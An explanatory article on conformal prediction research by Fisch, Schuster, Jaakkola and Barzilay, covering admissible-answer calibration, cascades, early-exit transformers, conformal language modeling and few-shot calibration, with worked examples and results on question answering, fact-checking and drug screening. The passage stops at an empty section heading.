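# Conformal prediction research by Adam Fisch, Tal Schuster, Tommi Jaakkola and Regina Barzilay

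## The standard coverage guarantee and why its prediction sets grow too large

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the scores of any machine-learning model into a set of answers with a proven error rate. Instead of the single answer an ordinary classifier gives for each input, a conformal classifier returns a prediction set containing every candidate answer it cannot rule out, which may be one candidate or several hundred. The user chooses the acceptable error rate, called the tolerance or ε, beforehand. A tolerance of 0.1 means that the sets should contain a correct answer at least 90% of the time. The probability that the set contains a correct answer is its coverage. In *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction*, the statistician Rina Foygel Barber traces the method to a 1998 conference paper by Alex Gammerman, Vladimir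 Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik and a 2005 book by Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer.

Between 2020 and 2022, Adam Fisch, Tal Schuster, Tommi Jaakkola and Regina Barzilay wrote three papers that each change one part of this method. *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) changed what counts as a correct answer. It appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2021. *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) changed where the calibration data come from, and *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) changed which error the user can bound. Both appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). All four researchers worked at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence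 Laboratory (CSAIL) for the first two papers, and Schuster had moved to Google Research by 2022. Fisch is first author on all three, though he and Schuster contributed equally to the ICLR paper and chose the order of their names at random. Their project page, MIT CSAIL's *Conformal Prediction* (2020), also lists a fourth joint paper, from April 2021, on faster inference in transformer networks.

All three papers address the problem that a prediction set can meet its guarantee and still be too large to use. When Fisch and colleagues ran the standard method with a 90% coverage target on questions whose answers lay somewhere in Wikipedia, it returned an average of 1,245.7 candidate answers per question. The method was working correctly, and sets that large result from how it picks its cut-off.

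### From scores to a cut-off

The original, "full" version of conformal prediction may have to refit the model for every candidate answer to every new input, which is hopelessly slow for a large neural network. The split version trains the model once and keeps some labelled data aside. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe that comes down to four steps:

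1. Train a model on one part of the labelled data and freeze it. Choose a nonconformity score $S(x,y)$, a number for how badly candidate $y$ fits input $x$. One minus the probability that the model gives to $y$ will do.
2. Take $n$ labelled examples that the model has never seen, the calibration set, and compute the score of the recorded answer in each. Call these scores $V_1,\dots,V_n$.
3. Sort them. The cut-off is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up.
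4. For a new input, score every candidate and keep each one whose score is at or below the cut-off.

With 99 calibration scores and ε = 0.1, $(99+1)\times 0.9 = 90$, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If each score is one minus the model's probability and the cut-off is 0.93, the prediction set for any new input contains every candidate with a probability of at least 0.07. The set has two members if the model puts 0.80 on one candidate, 0.09 on another and less than 0.07 on each of the others, but twelve if it puts 0.08 on each of twelve candidates.

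The "+1" accounts for the new example, whose correct answer has an unknown score. In 2021, Fisch and colleagues wrote the same rule by adding an infinite score, the worst case for the unknown one, to the calibration list and taking the 90% point of the resulting 100 numbers.

Their 2020 paper uses p-values instead, which look different and give the same set. For a candidate with score $v$, the p-value is roughly the share of calibration scores at least as bad:

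$$p = \frac{\#\{i : V_i > v\} + \tau\cdot\#\{i : V_i = v\} + 1}{n+1}$$

Here $\tau$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that handles ties, and the rule drops every candidate with a p-value of ε or less. In the example, assuming that no two calibration scores are equal, a candidate that scores just above 0.93 has nine calibration scores above it. Its p-value is 10/100, which equals 0.1, so the rule drops it. A candidate just below 0.93 has ten scores above it and a p-value of 11/100, so it stays. A candidate at exactly 0.93 has nine scores above it and one tie, which gives a p-value slightly above 10/100, so it also stays. As before, the rule keeps every candidate whose score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score.

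### Why the correct answer lands in the set

The coverage proof makes one assumption about the data, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new example is equally likely. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, and so are samples drawn without replacement from a fixed pool. Barber gives the example of a time series with dependent entries, which is not exchangeable even if it is stationary (its statistics stay constant over time).

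Add a hundredth score to the 99, namely the score of the new example's correct answer. The model and the score function came from separate data, so all 100 scores went through the same fixed function and are as exchangeable as the examples themselves. The hundredth score is therefore equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, ties aside, and with probability 90/100 it is among the 90 smallest. Whenever it is, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so it cannot exceed the 90th smallest of them. But that is the cut-off, so the correct answer stays in the set. In general, for any model and any distribution of the data,

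$$P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\big)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon,$$

where $X_{n+1}$ is the new input, $Y_{n+1}$ its correct answer and $C$ the prediction set. Without ties, coverage overshoots the target by at most $1/(n+1)$.

This argument is general because it doesn't depend on the quality of the model. It doesn't depend on the wrong answers either, which is why prediction sets can grow too large. The cut-off in the example is the tenth-worst score out of 99. Suppose that in the tenth-worst case the model gave the recorded answer a probability of only 0.001. The cut-off is then 0.999, and the prediction set for every later input includes each candidate with a probability of 0.001 or more. Few candidates qualify on an easy input, but up to a thousand can on a hard one. A handful of calibration examples on which the model did badly therefore determines the cut-off for all later inputs.

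Accepting more errors shrinks the sets. In Fisch and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the average set fell from 1,245.7 candidates at 90% coverage to 453.5 at 80% and 127.8 at 60%. A user who accepted failure on four questions in ten would still have, on average, more than a hundred answers to read for each question.

### What 90% coverage leaves open

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over inputs and calibration data, not for each input separately. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. Prediction sets that always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B still have 90% coverage. A user who knows the groups in advance can compute a separate cut-off for each, given enough data, but 90% coverage for every individual input cannot be achieved in general.

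The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, although a user normally has just one. With 99 calibration examples and ε = 0.1, coverage over all future inputs varies from one calibration set to another, following a Beta(90, 10) distribution with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. About one in ten calibration sets of this size gives coverage of 0.86 or less. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend around 1,000 calibration examples, which typically keeps coverage between 0.88 and 0.92.

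If new data differ in kind from the old, exchangeability fails and the guarantee goes with it. Such changes can be mundane. Martineau (2018), in *3Q*, reports an example that David Sontag gave at an MIT symposium on building guarantees into AI: hospitals alter the way they report patient data, and a model that ignores the change becomes unreliable. (Jaakkola spoke at the same event, on interpretability. He showed that training can make a model linear, or give it some other chosen property, in the neighbourhood of each input while the network as a whole stays flexible.)

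The guarantee is easy to satisfy. A classifier that returns every label has 100% coverage. Random numbers also work as nonconformity scores, because about 90% of all candidates then fall below the cut-off and the correct answer is among them 90% of the time. Such a set would hold about 36,000 sentences from the pool of about 40,000 that Fisch and colleagues used for fact-checking. Researchers therefore compare valid methods by predictive efficiency, meaning how small the prediction sets are while the guarantee holds.

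Most classifiers already report a probability for each answer. Returning the most probable candidates until their probabilities add up to 90% would work if the probabilities were accurate, but they often are not, particularly in modern neural networks. Fisch and colleagues objected in 2020 and again in 2021 that these probabilities come with no guarantee. Conformal prediction can start from the same probabilities, but it uses only their order. Using minus the logarithm of the probability as the score, instead of one minus the probability, changes the scores but not the prediction set. The user learns from the calibration set whether 0.07 is a high or a low probability for a correct answer. The first two papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, for the importance of performance guarantees and accurate uncertainty estimates.

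### Claims, molecules and laboratory budgets

Fisch and colleagues tested their methods on language processing and chemistry problems in all three papers, and on computer vision problems in the last two. Large sets cause different problems in language tasks than in chemistry. In fact-checking, the task is to find a text that supports or refutes a claim, and several of the millions of candidate snippets in Wikipedia may do so equally well. For the claim that Michael Collins took part in the Apollo mission to the moon, Fisch and colleagues point to the articles on Apollo 11, on Collins himself and on a 2019 film, any of which is enough. The standard guarantee covers only the one answer recorded in the data, so the set has to grow until it includes that answer. The computation needed for scoring also rises in proportion to the number of candidates. Set sizes vary widely by task. At 90% coverage,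 the standard sets averaged 13.8 sentences in fact-checking and 429.8 molecules in drug screening.

The chemistry grew out of earlier work by Jaakkola and Barzilay, who co-authored *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction* (Yang, Swanson and colleagues, 2019). The paper presents a neural network that treats a molecule as a graph and passes information along its bonds to predict a property such as solubility. The network matched or beat all the baseline models on 15 of 16 proprietary datasets from Amgen, BASF and Novartis, and on 11 of 19 public ones. But older models built on hand-designed descriptions could do better with up to about 1,000 training molecules, and many datasets in the field hold only hundreds or thousands. A calibration set has to come from the same small datasets, which leaves fewer molecules for training.

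In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020), again including Jaakkola and Barzilay, used the network for in-silico screening, which means using a model to choose which of many molecules to test in a laboratory. They trained it on 2,335 molecules, 120 of which stopped the growth of the bacterium *E. coli*, and then ranked 6,111 compounds that researchers had already investigated as treatments for human diseases. They tested 99 of the top-ranked compounds, and 51 worked. One was halicin, a former candidate diabetes drug that later cured infections in mice. They also searched more than 107 million molecules, tested 23 and found eight that worked.

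These are excellent hit rates by the standards of drug discovery, but they still mean 63 failed tests out of 122. Halicin ranked 89th, so a laboratory that tested only the top 80 molecules would have missed it, while testing the top 99 produced 48 failures. Stokes and colleagues chose molecules by score threshold, chemical structure and availability, but a chemist cannot use these criteria to work out in advance how many failures to expect. A standard conformal set would not have solved this problem, because it bounds the chance of missing the answer but not the number of wrong molecules. Fisch and colleagues, who used the same network to score molecules in 2022, complain of sets "inundated with noisy candidates" that use up time, materials and funding, sometimes in a search where no effective drug exists.

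The proof's assumption of exchangeability is also hard to meet in chemistry. Drug companies want predictions for molecules unlike those they have already tested, and Yang and colleagues found that a random split of the data imitates this poorly. Holding out whole families of molecules with the same core structure came much closer to industry's practice of training on older data and testing on newer data. According to HIIT's *MIT Professor Tommi Jaakkola shared his wisdom on applying AI in other fields* (2019), a report on a lecture he gave in Finland that year, Jaakkola regarded getting beyond the training data as a key challenge. He considered exploring new chemical spaces more valuable than working within the diversity already in the data, and proposed building in domain knowledge such as physics calculations. The interest in new kinds of molecules is a problem for a conformal guarantee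 over individual molecules, because old calibration scores are the poorest guide to the most valuable candidates. The difficulty is somewhat different in the screening experiments of 2020 and 2022. Their input is the property the chemist asks for and the molecules are the candidate answers, so the requests rather than the molecules have to be exchangeable, and a request unlike any in the calibration set falls outside the guarantee.

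## Accepting any correct answer and discarding candidates in stages

In their ICLR 2021 paper, Fisch and colleagues counted a prediction set as correct if it contained at least one admissible answer, meaning any answer good enough for the task, instead of requiring the one answer recorded in the data. They also introduced a way to save computation, in which models that need little compute discard weak candidates so that more demanding models have fewer to score.

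### At least one admissible answer

Each input $x$ has some full set of admissible answers, which nobody has written down. The dataset records one of them, $y$, and which one depends on accidents such as who annotated the example. To recover more of the set, the user supplies an admission function $g(x,y,\bar y)$. It takes the input, the recorded answer and another candidate $\bar y$, and returns 1 if that candidate is also acceptable and 0 if not. The candidates that get a 1 form the inferred admissible set $A(x,y)$, and the relaxed guarantee is

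$$P\big(C(X_{n+1})\cap A(X_{n+1},Y_{n+1})\neq\emptyset\big)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon.$$

For the Michael Collins claim, $A$ would contain the articles on Apollo 11, on Collins and on the 2019 film. An admission function for fact-checking could run a verification model on the claim with each text, and admit any text that gives nearly the same verdict score as the recorded text. For short answers to questions, Fisch and colleagues used a simpler rule, comparing strings after converting them to lowercase and removing punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the".

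Only the calibration step changes. Instead of the score of the recorded answer, each calibration example now contributes the lowest score among its admissible answers:

$$M_i=\min\{S(X_i,\bar y):\bar y\in A(X_i,Y_i)\}.$$

Suppose the nonconformity scores are 0.15 for the Apollo 11 article, 0.30 for the Collins article and 0.96 for the film article, and the annotator happened to record the film article. Standard calibration adds 0.96 to the list, which helps raise the cut-off. The new method adds 0.15. With 99 calibration examples and ε = 0.1, the cut-off under both methods is the 90th smallest score on the list.

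The coverage guarantee still holds because the method takes the minimum score within each example in the same way. The 99 minimum scores and the new example's minimum are therefore exchangeable, and the earlier ranking argument still applies. With probability at least 90%, the new minimum is at or below the cut-off, so the set includes the admissible answer with that score. The sets shrink on average because an example's lowest admissible score is never higher than the score of its recorded answer. The cut-off therefore cannot rise, and a lower cut-off keeps fewer candidates.

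All this assumes that the admission function makes no errors, meaning that $A$ contains the recorded answer and nothing that is truly unacceptable. A function that is too strict only makes the sets larger than necessary. Admitting wrong answers is more serious, because some of the minimum scores then come from wrong answers and a set can count as a success without containing a right one.

In an appendix, Fisch and colleagues sketch a correction for admission functions learned from data, which will make some errors. The user checks on a small labelled sample how often the best-scoring answer that the function accepts is wrong, and computes an upper limit on that error rate. If the answer is right at least 95% of the time, the method would aim for 0.90/0.95, or about 94.7%, to end up with 90%. The correction requires independent examples and a function that is no more likely to make mistakes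 on low-scoring answers than on others. They left the formal proof and any experiments to future work.

### Cascades

A cascade reduces the computation needed to score many candidates by running a sequence of models, starting with the least computationally demanding. Each model scores only the candidates that the earlier ones kept. In fact-checking, a keyword-matching formula can remove sentences on unrelated topics before a neural network scores the rest.

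The difficulty is that the correct answer now has to pass several tests. If each stage wrongly drops it up to 10% of the time, two stages can lose it up to 20% of the time and four stages up to 40%. Fisch and colleagues therefore combine a candidate's p-values into one corrected p-value, and drop the candidate if that is ε or less. They use two corrections from the statistics literature:

- Bonferroni multiplies each of the $m$ p-values by $m$ and takes the smallest result. It is valid however the tests depend on one another.
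- Simes sorts the p-values, multiplies the $i$-th smallest by $m/i$ and takes the smallest result. It drops at least as many candidates as Bonferroni, but it needs a form of positive dependence: roughly, an answer that scores badly under one model should tend to score badly under the others.

After the first stage, the later p-values are still unknown, so the algorithm sets them to 1, the highest possible value. Under both corrections, lowering any of the p-values can never raise the combined p-value. Any candidate discarded early would therefore also have failed the full series of tests.

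With two stages and ε = 0.1, a candidate with a first p-value of 0.04 has a corrected value of 0.08 under either Bonferroni or Simes, so the cascade drops it without running the second model. A candidate with a first p-value of 0.08 has a corrected value of 0.16, so it goes on to the second stage. If its second p-value is 0.09, Bonferroni doubles both p-values and takes the smaller result, 0.16, so the candidate stays. Simes doubles only the smaller p-value and leaves the larger at 0.09, which is below 0.1, so the cascade drops the candidate.

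Fisch and colleagues prove the cascade's coverage for a single recorded answer and state that the theorem "easily extends" to admissible answers, but the extension needs some care. Suppose each stage is calibrated on its own lowest admissible score, and the Apollo 11 article scores best under keyword matching while the film article scores best under the neural network. The first stage could drop the film article and the second could drop the Apollo 11 article, leaving neither, although each stage kept its own best answer. Calibrating all stages on the same admissible answer for each example avoids this. The cascades did reach their coverage targets in the experiments.

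### Results on questions, claims and molecules

The question-answering test used Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with short answers in Wikipedia. For each question, a retrieval model picked 100 passages from about 21 million, and a reader network proposed 50 answers from each passage, giving 5,000 candidates. The fact-checking test used the FEVER dataset, with 6,111 test claims. For drug screening, Fisch and colleagues built 5,000 test requests from ChEMBL, a database of molecules and their measured properties. Each request specified three properties, such as "active for A and B but not for C", and the task was to find at least one molecule that fit. The cascade had four stages for question answering and two for each of the other tasks.

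| Task, at 90% target | Standard set | Any admissible answer | With cascade | Share of p-values computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,245.7 | 198.0 | 235.1 | 0.59 |
| Fact-checking | 13.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.73 |
| Drug screening | 429.8 | 84.1 | 147.8 | 0.84 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from accepting any admissible answer. When the target was 90%, 98% or 99% of the standard sets already contained an admissible answer, so they were larger than necessary. The new calibration lowered that share to 90%. At a 60% target, the average set fell from 127.8 candidates to 10.6, few enough for a person to read.

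The same gain is available without conformal prediction. A plain score threshold, tuned on the calibration data with no finite-sample correction, gave almost the same sets as the standard method (an average of 1,243.8 candidates per question), and Fisch and colleagues note that such heuristics would also benefit from accepting any admissible answer. Conformal prediction adds a proof that the sets contain a correct answer at least as often as the chosen rate.

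The cascades produced weaker results. In drug screening, the cascade increased the average set size from 84.1 molecules with the stronger model alone to 147.8. The Bonferroni correction splits the error tolerance of 0.1 equally between the two models, so the cascade discards a molecule only if one of its p-values is 0.05 or less. Models that complement each other can make up for this stricter threshold. On SQuAD 2.0, where the system only has to find the answer in a paragraph known to contain it, the cascade reduced the average set size at 90% coverage from 1.98 candidates to 1.76.

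It is also hard to tell how much time the method saves, which Fisch and colleagues did not measure. They counted p-value computations relative to running every model on every candidate, and gave fast and slow models equal weight. A figure of 0.84 for two stages means the first model removed only about a third of the molecules. In question answering, three of the four scores come from the same run of the reader network, so skipping the last of them saves very little time.

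On the drug task, Simes's coverage fell below the target on validation data, probably because the dependence assumption did not hold, so Fisch and colleagues used Bonferroni there instead. They kept Simes for the two language tasks because it had worked on the validation data. The guarantee for those cascades therefore depends on an assumption that they checked only by experiment.

The question-answering figures also leave out the hardest cases. Of 3,610 test questions, Fisch and colleagues removed 715 because none of the 5,000 candidates was correct. A deployed system could not do this, because it would not know which questions had no correct candidate. If those questions count as failures, 90% coverage of the remaining 2,895 is about 72% coverage of all 3,610.

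### Stopping a model early

The four researchers soon applied staged testing within a single model. A transformer processes its input through a stack of layers, and the answer for easy inputs is often settled well before the last layer. In *Consistent Accelerated Inference via Confident Adaptive Transformers*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2021) added a small classifier after each layer to produce an early answer, and another to estimate whether that answer matches the full model's. The early answer is guaranteed to agree with the full model's at least 1 − ε of the time. It may therefore repeat the full model's mistakes, but calibration needs no labelled data because it compares early answers only with the full model's.

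A 24-layer model has 23 places to stop early, and a Bonferroni correction for 23 tests is so strict that the model usually runs many layers before stopping. Schuster and colleagues avoided the correction by reducing each calibration example to one number, much as the admissible-answer method does. For each example, they took the highest confidence among the layers whose answer differed from the final layer's, then set a single cut-off from these values. At 90% consistency, the model used 9.0 layers on average to classify film reviews, against 14.9 with Bonferroni. This time they also measured run time, and the new model took 55% of the full model's time on film reviews, 51% on news topics, 87% on fact verification and 98% on judging sentence similarity.

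When a model generates text, stopping its computation early on one word can change every word after it. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, a Google project without Jaakkola or Barzilay, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) therefore limited the quality loss over the whole text. They tested stopping thresholds in a fixed order from strict to lenient and halted at the first failure, which controls the error rate without dividing the tolerance among the tests. With an allowed quality loss of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, an eight-layer model wrote news summaries using an average of 1.73 layers per token (a word or part of a word) and ran about 3.5 times as fast. The decoder, the part that writes the text, performed about twice as many arithmetic operations because the confidence check covers the entire vocabulary after each layer. Hardware can run much of that work in parallel, so the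 model can be faster despite the extra computation.

Jaakkola returned to the idea with Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*. Their method stops a reasoning model when probes of its internal states indicate that further thinking no longer produces anything new. It cut thinking tokens by up to 60% without loss of performance on data like the calibration data, and by up to 20% on other data.

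### Admission rules for language models

A language model can produce an unlimited number of texts, so no method can score them all. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, including Schuster, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2023) samples responses one at a time. The procedure rejects a response if its estimated quality falls below one threshold or if its similarity to a response already in the set exceeds another. It stops when confidence in the set reaches a third threshold or after 20 samples.

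The thresholds must ensure, with 95% probability over the choice of calibration set, that at least a share 1 − ε of future prompts get a set containing an admissible response. To test one combination of thresholds, the method counts the calibration prompts on which that combination fails and computes the probability of seeing that many failures or fewer if the true failure rate were ε. With 100 prompts and ε = 0.1, the probability is about 2.4% for four or fewer failures and about 5.8% for five or fewer, so a combination tested alone passes only if it fails on at most four prompts.

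Quach and colleagues tested this on trivia questions, news summaries and chest X-ray reports, and the average failure rate never exceeded the target. On the trivia questions, stopping rules based on the model's own probabilities gave sets that were, averaged over tolerances, less than half as large as those from drawing a fixed number of samples. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) criticises sampling-based methods for assuming that the correct answer is among the samples, which it calls unrealistic. If 20 samples too often contain nothing admissible, no combination of thresholds passes, and the 2023 method abstains rather than giving a false guarantee.

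Later work has kept both ideas from the ICLR paper. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) has the same goal of at least one correct answer and uses the lowest score among the correct samples, but its cut-off can vary with the prompt. In *Conformal Autoregressive Generation* (2024), Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez filter in stages, discarding partial sequences after every token. They accept that the guarantee weakens as the text grows, from 99% after one step to about 60% after 50. *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (2024) introduces SCOPE-Gen, which passes a set of generated responses through several filters and calibrates each filter separately. It needs fewer admissibility checks than earlier methods, which helps when a human expert has to make them.

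Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, object to a different kind of filtering, which deletes doubtful claims from a finished response. What remains can be incoherent or useless, especially in mathematics, where later steps depend on earlier ones. Their method instead calibrates the sampling to favour responses with high confidence scores. It always counts an abstention as factual, so the guarantee alone does not ensure a useful answer.

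Choosing the admission rule has proved harder than the statistics. Quach and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the calibration rule is stricter than the true standard, and they regard judgements by real users as the most reliable rule, though a costly one. For summaries, they instead required a minimum word overlap with a human-written summary. This rule is not stricter than the true standard, because a summary can share most of its words with the reference and still get the main fact wrong. *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (2025) makes a similar objection for generated logic programs and admits a program only if a parser accepts it. But a program that parses can still give wrong results, so the guarantee covers only syntax.

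Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) tested such rules in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, for which radiologists judged 970 generated reports on 97 chest X-ray examinations. They compared these verdicts with automatic scores, including one from CheXbert, a program that extracts findings from a report. Quach and colleagues had required all 14 CheXbert labels to match those of the reference report, while the new study scored the overlap in positive findings. This overlap score had no positive correlation with the radiologists' verdicts (−0.13, confidence interval −0.34 to 0.09). The best automatic measure, which counts clinically significant errors, had a correlation of 0.70. The references are part of the problem, since the radiologists also found 30 of the 97 original human reports inadmissible.

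Kontogeorgis and colleagues then calibrated both conformal methods with CheXbert, aiming for 70% coverage, and measured coverage by the radiologists' standard. The 2023 method reached 75% to 76%, but only by returning almost all of the ten available reports. SCOPE-Gen returned about five and reached 67% to 68%. Returning all ten reports every time covered only 77% of the examinations, so no way of choosing among them could have reached 90%. When the researchers calibrated on the radiologists' own verdicts, with only 77 examinations, the 2023 method found usable thresholds in at most six of 100 random splits. The study covers one dataset and one report generator, and its examinations were not a random sample.

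## Using related tasks when a new task has few labelled examples

A new task may have too few labelled examples for the standard method to give useful predictions. With 16 calibration examples and a tolerance of 0.05, the cut-off should be the $\lceil 17\times 0.95\rceil$-th smallest score, or the 17th. There are only 16 scores, so the cut-off is infinite. A classifier then returns every label, and a model that predicts a number returns an infinitely wide interval. The highest finite cut-off is the largest of the 16 scores, which gives coverage of 16/17, or about 94%. A finite cut-off at 95% coverage needs at least 19 examples, and Fisch and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least a few hundred for precise sets.

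Earlier workarounds interpolated between the few available scores or modified the p-values, but they had no finite-sample guarantee. In their ICML 2021 paper, Fisch and colleagues used auxiliary tasks, which are related tasks with plenty of labelled data. For example, a chemist who has tested 16 molecules in a new assay (a laboratory test for one kind of biological activity) may have records from hundreds of older assays. The chemist can use those records to estimate how large a model's errors tend to be when it learns from only 16 examples.

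### Predicting the cut-off

The method splits the auxiliary tasks into training tasks and calibration tasks. It uses the training tasks to learn a scoring model that can adapt to a new task from $s$ examples. For images, Fisch and colleagues used a prototypical network, which turns each image into a vector and averages the vectors of each class's examples. A new image gets a low nonconformity score for a class if its vector is much closer to that class's average than to the others. For chemistry, a network shared by all assays turns each molecule into a vector, and a linear regression on the $s$ measured molecules predicts the activity of a new one. The nonconformity score is the absolute error of this prediction.

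A second model predicts the new task's cut-off from the same $s$ examples. Its inputs are leave-one-out scores. The scoring model scores each example using only the other $s-1$, because an image that had helped to form its own class average would look closer to that average than a new image does. High leave-one-out scores suggest a hard task that needs a high cut-off. For a 95% target, Fisch and colleagues used many further examples from each training task to estimate the score below which 95% of correct answers fall, then trained the second model to predict that score.

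The predicted cut-offs have no guarantee yet, so the last step corrects them on the $l$ calibration tasks. For calibration task $i$, let $\hat q_i$ be the predicted cut-off and $F_i(v)$ the share of correct answers that score $v$ or lower. The coverage of the predicted cut-off on that task is then $F_i(\hat q_i)$. The correction is the smallest amount that, added to every predicted cut-off, makes the average coverage high enough:

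$$\Lambda=\inf\Big\{\lambda:\ \frac{1}{l+1}\sum_{i=1}^{l}F_i(\hat q_i+\lambda)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

The prediction set for a new input contains every candidate that scores at or below the new task's predicted cut-off plus $\Lambda$. With 99 calibration tasks and a 95% target, the 99 coverages must add up to at least 95, an average of about 96%. If the predicted cut-offs cover only 93% on average, the method raises them all by the same amount, $\Lambda$, until average coverage reaches about 96%. If $\Lambda$ is 0.04 and the predicted cut-off for the new task is 0.60, the final cut-off is 0.64. $\Lambda$ can be negative if the predicted cut-offs were too high.

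Dividing by $l+1$ serves the same purpose as the "+1" in the standard method. If the new task's score distribution were known, one could choose the $\lambda$ that gives 95% average coverage over all $l+1$ tasks. If the tasks are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its correct answer would fall under the corrected cut-off with probability at least 95%. In practice the new distribution is unknown, so the formula sets its coverage to zero, which can only raise the correction. A 95% target therefore needs at least 19 calibration tasks, just as the standard method needs at least 19 examples.

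The exchangeability assumption applies to whole tasks rather than to individual examples. Molecules from one assay can resemble each other more than they resemble molecules from another, as long as the new assay could equally well have been any of the calibration assays. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas had already built prediction sets for exchangeable groups in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018). One of their methods calibrates on one random example from each group, which is valid but leaves most of the data unused. Fisch and colleagues added a cut-off that adapts to each new task.

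### Coverage averaged over tasks

The guarantee holds on average over tasks as well as inputs. If ten tasks have 100% coverage and ten have 90%, the average is 95%, which meets a 95% target. A user working on a single task cannot tell from the guarantee whether that task has 100% or 90% coverage.

The theorem also assumes that the score distribution $F_i$ of every calibration task is known exactly, but in practice one has only a sample from each. Fisch and colleagues argue that the guarantee then holds on average over the samples. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) later gave a full proof in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*. They pool the scores of all calibration groups, give each group a total weight of $1/(l+1)$ regardless of its size, and put the remaining $1/(l+1)$ on an infinite score. Their cut-off is the $1-\varepsilon$ quantile of this weighted list. If one first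 subtracts each task's predicted cut-off from its scores, the result is exactly the correction above, computed from samples. Their proof doesn't require known distributions. It assumes only that the groups, including their sizes, are exchangeable and that the examples within each group are exchangeable. If there are no ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most $2/(l+1)$.

Fisch and colleagues offer a stricter version for users who have just one calibration set. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of calibration examples, coverage averaged over tasks is at least $1-\varepsilon$. This version replaces ε with a smaller tolerance and requires tasks and examples to be independent, a stronger condition than exchangeability. With 100 calibration tasks of 1,000 examples each, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula lowers the tolerance to about 0.035. With 100 examples per task, the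 tolerance falls to about 0.002. The method would then need nearly 500 calibration tasks to set a finite cut-off, so with 100 it would include every possible answer.

Coverage on each separate task approaches at least $1-\varepsilon$ as the number of labelled examples from the new task, $s$, increases, provided that the predicted cut-off converges on the true one. On the image tasks, the error in the predicted cut-off shrank with more examples. Fisch and colleagues give the coverage result little emphasis, since standard conformal prediction also works once there are enough examples.

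### Images, relations and assays

Fisch and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task:

- **Images:** miniImageNet has 100 classes of photographs. Each task was to sort images into ten classes that the model had not seen in training, given 16 examples of each.
- **Relations:** FewRel consists of Wikipedia sentences that mention two entities, labelled with one of 100 relationships between them. Each task again had ten new classes and 16 examples of each.
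- **Assays:** from ChEMBL, they took 296 assays, 208 for training, 44 for validation and 44 for testing. Each task was to predict a molecule's activity from 16 measured molecules.

Each image and relation task had 160 labelled examples, but only 16 per cut-off, because the aim was to guarantee coverage for each class separately. The comparison method was standard conformal prediction on the new task's own examples. The table gives the average number of labels in the set or, for assays, the average width of the interval.

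| Target | Images, standard | Images, predicted cut-off | Relations, standard | Relations, predicted cut-off | Assays, standard | Assays, predicted cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10.00 | 3.80 | 10.00 | 1.65 | infinite | 3.44 |
| 90% | 4.22 | 2.85 | 1.84 | 1.39 | 3.28 | 2.62 |
| 80% | 2.38 | 1.89 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 2.08 | 1.95 |

Both methods used a scoring model learned from the auxiliary tasks, so the gains come from how the cut-off is set. The new method met its coverage target on average in every case.

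The 95% row makes the improvement look larger than it is. With 16 examples, the standard method already uses the worst score as its cutoff at a 90% target, so its coverage there was 94%. For images, the standard method therefore gives 94% coverage with 4.22 labels, while the new one gives 95% with 3.80. For relations, the figures are 1.84 and 1.65. Most of the drop from ten labels comes from one percentage point of coverage that 16 examples alone cannot provide. At an 80% target, where rounding matters less, the new sets were 21% smaller for images and 10% smaller for relations, but the intervals for assays were only 6% narrower.

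The stricter version gave only slightly larger prediction sets on images and relations, averaging 3.98 and 1.71 labels at 95%. On assays, where there were far fewer tasks, it widened the interval from 3.44 to 5.25. At 80%, its intervals (2.16) were wider than the standard method's.

These intervals are finite, but many would be too wide for a chemist to decide whether a molecule is worth pursuing. The assay values are pChEMBL values, which express activity as a negative base-10 logarithm of concentration, and the paper mentions no rescaling. On that scale, the ends of an interval of width 3.44 differ by a factor of about 2,750. Such an interval could run from 10 nanomolar, which is very potent, to about 28 micromolar, which is weak. Even at 80% coverage, where the width is 1.95, the ends differ by a factor of about 90.

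In each of 5,000 trials, Fisch and colleagues randomly divided a pool of tasks into calibration tasks and one target task, which made the tasks exchangeable. A real new assay may not be exchangeable with earlier ones, since somebody chose to run it, perhaps because it differs from them. Fisch and colleagues also did not report results for a single cut-off shared by all tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from predicting a cut-off for each task and how much from having more calibration data.

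### Guarantees for individual tasks

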